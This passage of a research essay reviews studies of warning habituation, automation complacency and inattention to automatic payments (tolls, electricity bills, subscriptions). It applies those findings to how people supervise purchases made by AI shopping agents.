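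The same reasoning applies to purchases. Suppose a shopper approves purchases made by an agent, and one in 20,000 contains a mistake that costs $2,000, such as a non-refundable holiday in the wrong month. The expected loss is ten cents per purchase. If careful reading catches four out of five mistakes, it saves an average of eight cents per purchase. For someone whose time is worth $24 an hour, eight cents is worth 12 seconds. If reading the screen properly takes 30 seconds, or 20 cents' worth of time, the shopper is better off skimming.

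Suppose a million people reason this way. They make 200 million purchases a year, and 10,000 of those contain the $2,000 mistake. Careful reading would have prevented 8,000 of these mistakes. Skimming is still cheaper overall, because reading every screen would have used $40 million of people's time to save $16 million. But adding up the losses counts one household losing $2,000 the same as a thousand households losing $2 each. Many people would gladly give up some time every week to avoid a $2,000 loss, for the same reason they buy insurance.

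Shoppers can't easily learn about this risk from experience, either. At 200 purchases a year, the average person would encounter the costly mistake once in a century, and every year without it seems to confirm that reading the prompts is pointless.

Prompts are much easier to justify if they appear only on risky purchases. Suppose all the $2,000 mistakes occur among the most expensive 1% of purchases. Reading only those screens carefully would cost about $400,000 in people's time and still save $16 million. Herley's argument is therefore strong against prompts that appear everywhere, but much weaker against rare prompts that are usually right. The browser data fit this fairly well, since most people obeyed the malware and phishing warnings.

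Both calculations leave out habituation. They assume that a shopper who skims the screens for 99 cheap purchases will read the hundredth carefully because it matters more. If skimming has become automatic by then, the shopper may not notice the difference.

### From harmless notices to serious ones

People can tune out a prompt they have never seen if it looks like others they have learned to dismiss. Psychologists call this generalisation.

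Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, ran a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Fewer people agreed when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. More agreed when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the long text users must accept before installing a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept blindly. The experiment's size and real setting make the result convincing, but this explanation is an inference, because the researchers varied only the dialog and did not control how many licence agreements each person had seen.

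Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) did control what people had seen beforehand in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue". For half of the participants, a security warning replaced the first score box. The other half saw the warning after 14 score boxes.

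Two of the warnings, a request for location access and a request to install a browser extension, looked much like the score box. Among people who had seen no score boxes, about 25% accepted each request. Based on the odds in the researchers' statistical model, about 46% accepted the location request after 14 boxes, and 39% accepted the extension. The evidence for the extension is weaker because the increase was only just significant at a lenient threshold. Acceptance of two other warnings, which looked quite different from the score box, did not change significantly.

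Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning after 14 score boxes dismissed it no faster than those who saw it at the start. However, the experiment showed many boxes in about five minutes, under time pressure, and participants may have become absorbed in the task. Everyday notifications are more spread out, but there are far more of them. Android users in one large sample received about 26 a day.

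A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same effect. It argues that the carry-over can happen even when people consciously distinguish a security warning from an ordinary notice, because habituation is unconscious. If so, telling shoppers to watch for the important prompts may not help much. But making those prompts look different, or changing how people respond to them, reduced the effect.

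### What carries over to purchases

An agent's payment screen can easily meet the conditions for habituation, because it has the same layout each time and most of the purchases it shows are fine. It is also less informative than a browser's malware warning, which appears only when the browser suspects malware. A wallet that requires approval for every purchase shows the same screen whether the purchase is good or bad, so seeing the screen gives the shopper no sign that anything is wrong. In this respect it is closer to the score box in the Batman experiment.

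Habituation could also generalise between prompts that people answer in the same way. Many people unlock their phones with a fingerprint or Face ID dozens of times a day, and ChatGPT Wallet uses the same methods to approve payments. If so, shoppers may give even their first payment screen less attention than they should. This is a guess based on the security experiments, and a study of real payments could prove it wrong.

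Sellers can also take advantage of the moment just after a purchase. In *I Didn’t Want That! An Experiment on Interventions for Deceptive Post-Transaction Marketing*, Nochenson and Grossklags studied offers that appear at this point, which customers often find unwanted or even deceptive. A customer who has just clicked through several checkout pages could easily mistake such an offer for another step of the same order.

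Other features of purchases should make people more attentive than they were to certificate warnings. A price is concrete, and shoppers know best what they asked for, so anyone who asked for groceries under $120 can see that $190 is wrong. By contrast, few people know what an untrusted issuer is, and Chrome users opened the explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

Bad purchases also sometimes have visible consequences. The wrong yoghurt arrives, or an unexpected charge appears on the card statement, and the shopper has a reason to look harder next time. Mistakes are common enough in some kinds of shopping to make reading prompts worthwhile. In Visa's tests, agents bought something without meeting the benchmark's requirements in about 23% of runs, whereas careful readers of Herley's certificate errors found only false alarms.

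People who ignore a prompt may still stay alert to danger. Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025) propose in *When Tuning Out Helps* that viewers of short videos who stop studying warning labels may develop quick reflexes that keep them wary of misinformation. An experienced shopper might likewise sense that a total is too high without really reading the screen. So far the theory is supported only by pilot data, and staying alert may not be enough to change what people do. The students in the app-store experiment remained worried about the risky permissions but still installed more and more of the apps.

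A concrete price also protects shoppers only against mistakes that change the price. They may keep noticing a total in large type long after they have stopped noticing the delivery address, or the line that turns a single purchase into a monthly subscription. Even a plain reference to money may not hold people's attention for long. Permission to charge a credit card was one of the four permissions that the students had to refuse, but the researchers analysed all four together, so the students may have kept noticing that one for longer than the others.

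## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A shopper can read every word on a payment screen without checking the purchase. Someone who sees "two litres of whole milk, $4.20" may read it as a notice of what the agent has done. Checking means comparing that line with something else, such as the original request or the shop's own page, and expecting that the two might differ. A new layout can bring back attention that has faded through habituation. It helps much less when a shopper has come to believe that the agent gets things right, because they read the screen but see no need to look further.

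Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone had an agent to buy the milk.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that they then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. People are bad at this. Earlier laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

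Alarms can automate some of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge expected operators to do this poorly too once the equipment had worked acceptably for a long time. One traditional remedy was to have them log readings at intervals, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a machine's decisions. If the computer is used because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person can't redo its work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Similarly, a traveller whose agent has compared 400 flights can judge whether the fare seems reasonable, but would have to search again to find out whether there was a better one.

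Operators also lose the knowledge they need to recognize a bad result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Someone who hasn't done their own grocery shopping for two years may no longer know what butter costs.

Constant checking can make performance worse. In a study Bainbridge cites, operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge did not favour adding artificial failures to keep people alert either, because operators would stop trusting the system. Nearly thirty years after *Ironies of Automation*, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the ironies remained, although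 computers had become faster and more reliable.

### Twenty minutes in a simulated cockpit

Bainbridge's account of monitoring was an argument based on other people's studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of it directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four sessions of 30 minutes. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but sometimes missed one, and the participants were supposed to catch those it missed.

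For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changeable one. The constant group included people whose routine was always poor, so consistency may also put people at ease, as a good record does.

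The effect vanished when participants had only the systems to watch. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So the failures were visible enough, but people missed them when they had other work to do, apparently because they gave their attention to the tasks the routine didn't handle. This doesn't refute Bainbridge's point about dull displays, since a 30-minute session only just reaches the point where vigilance is supposed to fail.

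People who use a shopping agent nearly always have something else to do, which is often why they delegated the shopping. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar point about AI agents in general. The user is pursuing a goal of their own while also judging the agent's choices, approving its actions and trying to foresee what could go wrong. They go further and argue that long use of such systems wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws on the older research, not a new test of it. (Experiments on people supervising AI agents are a separate matter.)

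If the simulator result also applies to shopping, a shopper might catch more mistakes by going through the basket at the kitchen table than by approving it between two meetings, even if both take the same time.

### Attention, workload and trust

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Until then, researchers had mostly studied the two separately, complacency in people monitoring machines and bias in people taking advice from them.

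In this account, a heavy workload forces people to neglect something, and trust helps determine what. The automated task is a natural choice because it seems to need little attention. If nothing goes wrong, people learn that less checking was enough and check even less the next time. Noticing a failure leads them to check more, but people who check less also notice fewer failures, so they may be slow to correct course. For example, a shopper who hasn't noticed that their agent has been ordering slightly overpriced coffee for months sees no reason to check more.

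Trust alone doesn't reliably predict whether shoppers will check the basket. Those who trust the system may still check out of curiosity if they have time, and those who distrust it may skip the check if they are in a hurry.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experienced operators as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also thought that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, but experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues suggest that this claim is a little too strong.

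### Errors of omission and commission

People who rely on a machine's advice can make two kinds of error. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a shopper might never discover that a sofa is non-returnable because the agent didn't mention it. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's advice without checking other information, or even when that information contradicts it. For example, a shopper might buy a printer cartridge because the agent reports that it fits, even though the box lists other printers.

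Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map, and responded when any of several gauges went into the red. There were 100 map and gauge events in all. Half the students had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the map and gauges.

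The aid was right on 88 events. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students who had it that it could make both kinds of mistake, and that the other instruments were always accurate. These are the average numbers of events that the students handled correctly:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
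| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows by subtraction from the other averages.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

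The students who used the aid still did better overall than those who worked alone. They handled about eleven more events correctly when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If all events matter equally, the aid is worth using. It stops being worth using if the mistakes people make when it fails are more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary mistakes. An agent's owner faces the same trade-off. Someone who used to forget the bin bags every other week may be better off with an agent that never forgets them, even if it occasionally buys the wrong size and nobody notices, but not if it occasionally makes a booking for the wrong month.

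Too much faith in the aid can't easily explain these results. The students relied on it heavily even though they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also seemed to gain little from checking less, because they were no better with the joystick than the other students and found the experiment just as difficult.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person or special training would help. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a recommendation gives a trained person something to question, but when the system gives no alert, the person has to remember to check unprompted.

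Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared. Shoppers may similarly misremember checking a delivery date.

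### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

People are also more likely to miss mistakes when they are rare, even if no machine is giving advice. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from visual search, the task of finding a particular object in a cluttered picture.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, half-transparent objects, like the contents of a suitcase on an airport scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

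Larger differences appeared in a game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

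The effect seems to arise because people give up sooner on each picture and demand stronger evidence before they report a target. They find fewer of the real targets but also raise fewer false alarms (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*), as one would expect if they were demanding stronger evidence.

It can be reasonable to demand more evidence before refusing a purchase when the agent is usually right. Suppose approving a wrong purchase costs a shopper $20, and refusing a good one costs $5 because they have to arrange it again. They should refuse when the odds that the purchase is wrong are higher than one to four. If the agent gets one purchase in five wrong, the odds are already one to four before the shopper looks at anything, so even a weak warning sign, such as an unfamiliar brand name, should lead them to refuse. If it gets one in 200 wrong,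 the odds start at one to 199, and the shopper should approve the purchase despite the unfamiliar brand. To justify refusing, a warning sign would have to be about 50 times as common among wrong purchases as among good ones.

Even an ideal reviewer should catch a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves, but the shopper can still end up with fewer bad purchases. If an agent gets 200 purchases in 1,000 wrong and the shopper catches 90% of them, 20 bad purchases go through. If it gets five wrong and the shopper catches only 30%, three or four go through. The remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, though, and could still be expensive.

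Giving up a search early is harder to defend when the stakes are high. Some misses, though, happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last response, and the participants caught many of their own mistakes. They had got into a rhythm of answering "no" and answered before they had finished looking.

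But the effect isn't limited to hurried volunteers. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the share of cancers missed in breast screening at around 20% or 30%, and suggests that radiologists may miss about half of those because cancer is rare in the images they read. It adds that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this, so telling oneself that the search is important doesn't help much.

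Rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. As a target becomes scarce, people widen their idea of it and count cases they would once have let pass, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Shoppers who hardly ever see a serious mistake might start to treat a slightly green banana as one. Cox examines whether feedback helps to determine which of the two effects appears. This matters for purchases because shoppers get feedback on only some mistakes. They notice when they receive the wrong yoghurt, but not when the system misses a cheaper flight.

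The percentages from these experiments probably don't apply to shopping, because a wrong item in a grocery order is printed in plain type rather than obscured by overlapping objects, and the shopper knows roughly what should be there. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, especially for long baskets, where the shopper has to search for errors and can stop at any line.

### Is "complacent" an explanation or a verdict?

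Some researchers think the word "complacency" has done more harm than good. In a passage from 2000 quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki objected that calling people complacent blames them for missing signals when the system's design may be at fault.

They also made a more technical objection, that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, and should look at each one only as often as its failures justify. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures while looking elsewhere. If the right policy is to check one order in ten, a shopper who follows it will miss about nine in ten faulty orders. To show that someone checked too little, a critic first has to work out how much checking would have been right.

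In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism, with complacency as their main example. They called complacency a folk model, an everyday idea presented as a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They also argued that no observation can prove these models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

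Accident reports give this criticism some support. In May 2015, a British track crew had a near miss with a train while walking back from work on a line that was still open. They had made the same walk safely earlier that day. Aerossurance reports that everyone in the team agreed complacency was a factor, but the earlier safe walk already explains what they did, and the word seems to add only disapproval. Investigators who reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 classed 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity", a category too broad to distinguish much between cases.

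The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones suggested that it is more useful to ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. Shoppers who don't know that the agent may switch to a third-party seller need to be told, but those who know and don't mind may need nothing.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They defended three related ideas that had come under the same attack: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance itself, so claims about them can be tested and found false. This is a good defence of those three ideas, but it doesn't cover complacency. A researcher can measure how much someone trusts a machine without learning whether they checked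 it too little.

The simulator experiments stand up to the criticism better than the accident reports do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh chose the conditions in advance, and detection could have been the same in all of them, as it was when monitoring was the only task. Evidence could therefore have overturned the claim that people miss more of a machine's failures when they are busy and it behaves steadily. The 1993 result doesn't settle whether the participants with the steady machine were wrong to let their attention drift. They may have checked the right amount, while those with the less steady machine checked too much.

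Skitka's results go a little further. If the students with the aid had been saving their attention for something more useful, they should have tracked better than the others, but they didn't. Even this isn't conclusive, because their attention may have gone to the events the aid announced, which they handled better.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) that their field still treats the variability of human behaviour as something to eliminate or control, even though few of its usual solutions would work without that variability. People who relax when things go well and look harder when something seems odd are showing this kind of variability. It would be strange to call their relaxing a defect while relying on them to look harder when something seems odd.

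### What would an experiment have to measure?

Researchers can partly answer the objection by recording what people check instead of inferring it from what they miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They measured how much information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and found that people generally looked at less than they needed to verify it. Those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, though not all of them did. People who had seen the aid fail a few times during training checked more than people who had not.

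That separates the checking from its outcome, a distinction Dekker and Hollnagel had found missing. It doesn't fully answer Moray, because complete verification may be more than a sensible person would do. For a shopping agent, how much checking is sensible would depend on money and time. Suppose a mistake costs $30 to put right, and a proper check takes a minute, catches 80% of mistakes and uses 40 cents' worth of the shopper's time. Checking every order is then worthwhile if the agent gets more than about one order in 60 wrong. A shopper who never checks is therefore complacent if the agent gets one order in 50 wrong, but sensible if it gets one in 100 wrong.

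An experiment would need to plant mistakes at a known rate, with known costs, and record which product pages and order lines people open. Some of the mistakes would need to be obvious to anyone who looked, because a person who studies a misleading page and approves it was deceived rather than complacent. A comparison group should get the same baskets without being told that an agent chose them, to separate the effect of relying on software from the ordinary difficulty of reading a long list.

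Participants would also have to say how often they think the agent errs. After 50 good orders, a shopper can't tell whether the agent errs once in 50 orders or once in 100, since an agent with the higher error rate still has about a 36% chance of getting 50 straight orders right. Someone who skips the check because they reasonably believe the lower rate has made a bad estimate from little evidence. It is fair to call shoppers complacent if they say the agent errs once in 20 orders, know what a mistake costs, have a minute to spare and still don't look.

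## Do people keep watching payments that run automatically?

Most laboratory studies of complacency last a few hours and don't put participants' own money at stake. With automatic payments, a person agrees once, for example to a toll account or a subscription, and money then leaves their bank account without another decision. Economists have used these arrangements to study, over much longer periods, whether people keep track of what they pay and what happens to prices and spending when they don't.

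### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

Toll roads in the United States have offered electronic payment since the late 1980s. The toll authority takes the money from the driver's account as the car passes. To find out whether drivers still knew what they were paying, Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTAX*, surveyed 214 people who had driven to an antiques show on the Massachusetts Turnpike in 2007. Of those who had paid electronically, 62% would not name a figure until the interviewer pressed them to guess, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash. Once everyone had guessed, 85% of the electronic payers were wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers. An earlier survey of regular commuters across the Hudson River found a similar gap.

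A driver who doesn't know the toll isn't necessarily making a mistake. The average toll in the Massachusetts survey was about $1.15, and a driver who would take the turnpike at any likely price has little reason to remember it. But if enough drivers stop noticing the toll, the people who set it can raise it more easily.

Finkelstein collected toll histories for 123 roads, bridges and tunnels, averaging about 50 years each. Some adopted electronic payment, in different years, and others never did, so Finkelstein could compare each toll's growth before and after adoption with toll growth elsewhere. After adoption, tolls rose about 1.5 percentage points a year faster, when the average increase was 2% a year. By the time drivers paid about 60% of tolls electronically, which took around 14 years, tolls were 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. Cash tolls rose too, so if inattention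 was the cause, drivers who paid cash were charged more because other drivers had stopped noticing the toll.

Two other results suggest that inattention was the cause. Under cash collection, a 10% increase in the toll reduced traffic by about 0.6%, and this small response weakened as electronic payment spread. Toll increases under cash collection were also about 75% smaller in state election years than in other years. There was no sign of this under electronic payment, apparently because officials had less to fear from voters who didn't know what they paid.

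Tolls might instead have risen because electronic payment saves drivers time, which would let authorities charge more for a better service. If so, tolls should have risen most on roads where drivers used to stop most often, but Finkelstein found weak evidence that they rose less there. The authorities chose when to adopt the system, so this was not an experiment, but traffic, revenue and tolls showed no unusual changes in the years just before adoption. Finkelstein could not determine whether drivers were worse off overall, because the extra money may have paid for better roads.

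### Higher electricity bills

Households have more control over their electricity bills than drivers have over tolls, because they can use less electricity. In *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, Sexton (2015) studied customers of Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, from 1994 to 2010. The study compared changes in electricity use among customers who enrolled in automatic payment with changes among those who didn't. Enrolling led households to use 4% to 6% more electricity and businesses to use about 8% more, according to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015).

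Sexton's explanation is that people who pay automatically don't need to open the bill, so they notice the price less and use electricity as if it cost less. Consistent with this, low-income customers used 7% more on "budget billing", which spreads the year's cost over equal payments, so their monthly payment didn't rise when they turned up the heating.

Finkelstein's survey complicates this explanation, because electronic payers who got the toll wrong overestimated it by $1.33 on average, more than the toll itself. So people who stop looking at a price don't always assume it is low. Sexton's billing records don't show what customers thought they were paying, but in both studies people's behavior was less closely tied to the actual price when payment was automatic.

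Customers also chose when to enrol. A couple who have just had a baby might set up automatic payments because they are busy, and use more electricity because they are at home all day. Comparing them with other households doesn't separate the effect of automatic payments from the effect of the baby, since both changes happened at the same time.

Even if Sexton is right about the cause, the extra spending isn't all waste. A 5% increase on a $120 monthly bill is $6, and the household gets a warmer or cooler home in return and also avoids late payments. Sexton told Duke Today that, for many people, following electricity prices may not be worth the time. The records don't measure comfort or regret, so they can't distinguish customers who are content to pay a little more from those who would be annoyed to find out.

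### What happens when the card expires

Subscriptions pose the same difficulty, because bank records look identical whether a subscriber loves the service or has forgotten it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) got around this by looking at the months when people's payment cards were replaced. A new card usually has new details, which the subscriber must enter to keep the service, so someone who does nothing loses the subscription instead of staying subscribed as before.

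The researchers followed about 635,000 sign-ups to ten large US subscription services. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers who remained fell by about 2 percentage points. Around the time of a card replacement, it fell by about 8 points a month for two months. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers at that point. Subscribers who still wanted the service could have entered the new card number, so many of those who left had presumably been paying for something they no longer valued.

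To estimate how much money this brought in, Einav and colleagues built a model in which the value of a service to each subscriber changes from month to month. Fully attentive subscribers would cancel as soon as the value fell below the price, but real subscribers make a decision only in some months. The researchers used the drop at card replacement to estimate how often, and the average across the ten services was 18% of months. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a service pays for between four and five extra months before cancelling.

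In this model, inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, with increases ranging from 14% to 230% across services. Subscribers to the service with the largest increase stayed for 14.2 months on average and would have stayed for only 3.9 if they had been paying attention.

But some people who let a subscription lapse may have liked it and not bothered to find their new card. The researchers built a second model, in which everyone pays full attention but both cancelling and renewing take effort. It fitted the data nearly as well and gave an even larger average increase in revenue, about 120%. Einav and colleagues can't separate inattention from effort with their data, but they think inattention probably matters more. Their estimates offer some support, because for three services the effort would have to be at least three times the average new subscriber's benefit, which seems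 too much for typing in a card number.

About 20% of people who dropped a service for at least two months came back within the 25 months of data, so not every lapse was a deliberate decision to cancel. Some people may also have moved the subscription to another card, which the researchers couldn't see. Both would make forgetfulness look more common than it was. But some sellers can update card details automatically, which would hide some of the forgetfulness.

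### Readers who saw it coming

Einav and colleagues started with people who had already subscribed, so they left out anyone who decided not to subscribe because they expected to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, looked for those people in an experiment with 1.4 million readers of a large European newspaper.

Readers who reached the paywall in the summer of 2018 saw an offer for a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. The researchers randomly set some trials to end on their own and others to become paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled. The subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers had to enter their payment details for either kind of trial, so the offer that renewed automatically took no more effort to accept.

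During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically than when it did not. This suggests that some readers noticed how the trial would end and were not sure they would cancel in time. By the end of the study, 20 months after the trials, the automatic offer had reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%.

Readers who accepted the automatic offer tended to stay subscribed longer than they wanted. For several months after the trials, readers who had seen that offer spent more days subscribed than the others, but the difference faded and had reversed by the end. Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who wanted to leave had an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At the full price, that person would make about €200 in unwanted payments, on average, before cancelling. Einav and colleagues found a similar chance of failing to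 cancel, using a different method in a different country.

The researchers also had data on what people read, which card networks don't have. More than half of those who stayed subscribed after an automatic trial didn't visit the site in the next two weeks. As a group, they viewed 62% fewer pages than readers who had actively renewed. People who pay €19.99 a month for a newspaper they don't read are unlikely to be satisfied subscribers, though a few may have been on holiday during those two weeks.

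Miller and colleagues estimate from these patterns that a little under half of the readers were prone to inertia, and that about 92% of those knew it. The 92% figure depends on a simplification: in the model, people are either fully aware of their inertia or completely unaware of it. Some readers may also have turned the offer down because they disliked being pushed. The researchers found signs of this in readers who seemed likely to value the newspaper but were still staying away long after the trial, when both groups could buy the same subscriptions.

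The experiment weakens the idea that sellers can double their income simply by making renewal automatic. By month 16, the newspaper's total revenue no longer differed significantly between the two kinds of offer. But readers who wrongly expected to cancel on time were up to five times as common among those who accepted the automatic offer as among readers in general, because those who realized they might not cancel on time had turned it down.

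### When is forgetting a fair price?

Checking an automatic payment every month can cost more in time than it saves in unwanted charges. Suppose a streaming service costs $15 a month, and there is a 2% chance each month that the subscriber stops wanting it. Deciding whether to keep it takes two minutes, which is worth 80 cents at $24 an hour. Checking every month therefore costs 80 cents a month. Checking every three months costs about 57 cents a month, with 27 cents in time and 30 cents in unwanted charges.

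Now suppose the chance of losing interest is 8% a month. Checking every three months then costs about $1.47 a month, so checking monthly is worth the trouble. This rate is nearer to what Einav and colleagues found. In their inattention model, subscribers who eventually cancelled would have done so after 13 months on average if they had been fully attentive. For such services, paying for four or five unwanted months is hard to defend as a sensible way to save time, even though each payment is small.

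### Reminders and ways out

A reminder could save people from having to remember to check their automatic payments. According to Eser's *Regulating Inertia*, many automatic-renewal laws already require reminders for yearly subscriptions, but not for contracts shorter than a year. Eser proposes extending the requirement to all subscriptions without a time limit. Exempting monthly contracts seems strange, since a small monthly charge is easier to overlook than a large yearly one.

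A reminder that people can ignore is very different from one they have to answer, because if someone ignores an email about an upcoming renewal, the payment goes through anyway. Finkelstein compared toll authorities that automatically sent drivers monthly statements with those that made drivers request them, and found no clear difference in how fast tolls rose. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect, but it gives little reason to rely on statements.

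Einav and colleagues simulated the stricter kind, in which a subscription ends unless the customer renews it. Requiring renewal every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. They don't recommend requiring it every month, because satisfied subscribers would have to keep renewing when they'd rather not think about it. They suggest that sellers of digital services could ask only customers who have stopped using their accounts, which would mostly spare those who still want the service.

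Sexton favours a monthly confirmation step for electricity, with a single click or a text message that the customer must read before the payment goes through. This would take little time, but it would bring back some of the late payments that automatic payment had eliminated. After two years of clicking, customers might also approve payments without noticing the amount.

Sellers can also influence how closely people watch automatic payments. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) presents a model in which a company chooses the length of a free trial partly for its effect on whether customers will remember to cancel. The model describes what companies could gain, and Miller and colleagues' results give it little support. Longer trials led to somewhat higher subscription later, but this also happened when the trials ended automatically, so forgetting to cancel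 can't be the whole reason.

Even people who remember a subscription may have trouble cancelling it. The newspaper in the experiment let readers subscribe on its website, but they had to telephone, write or use a contact page to cancel. A well-known example is Amazon Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and then making it hard for them to leave. According to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*, the cancellation process was reportedly called "Iliad" inside Amazon, after Homer's epic, and customers had to go through several screens, turn down offers and confirm their decision repeatedly.

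The case went to trial on 22 September 2025 and settled on the fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that 35 million people were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025). A spokesman said the company and its executives had always followed the law, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*. The settlement therefore doesn't establish how many members were trapped and how many were happy to pay.

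Under the settlement, Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime, in place of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The company must state the price, the dates of charges and whether the membership renews automatically. It must also let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay.

These terms address two problems that foresight and reminders don't solve. The newspaper's readers could protect themselves because they knew what they were signing up for, but people who don't realise they have joined Prime can't plan ahead for it. A reminder also does little for a member who has already tried to leave and given up at the fourth screen.

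But making cancellation easy doesn't help people who have forgotten they are paying. Miller and colleagues estimate that readers would have paid only about 22 cents to avoid the trouble of cancelling the newspaper, despite the phone calls and letters. If that is right, nearly all of the delay came from readers not getting round to cancelling, and a one-click button would have changed little.

### An agent buys something different each time

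A subscriber who has been happy for a year can reasonably expect next month to be much the same. A newspaper subscriber, for example, gets new articles from the same newsroom at a price they already know. A shopping agent chooses new items, so its owner's past satisfaction is weaker evidence about the next purchase. Twelve good grocery orders are some evidence that the thirteenth will be good, but very little evidence that the agent will choose a first laptop well. Visa's tests showed that even past success at the same task does not guarantee success the next time.

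The cost of inattention is also harder to predict when an agent does the buying. The newspaper's readers could estimate the cost of a forgotten subscription because the offer stated the price. People who give an agent standing permission to buy can foresee that they will stop checking the orders, but not what the agent will buy while they aren't looking. A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't make it easier to predict.

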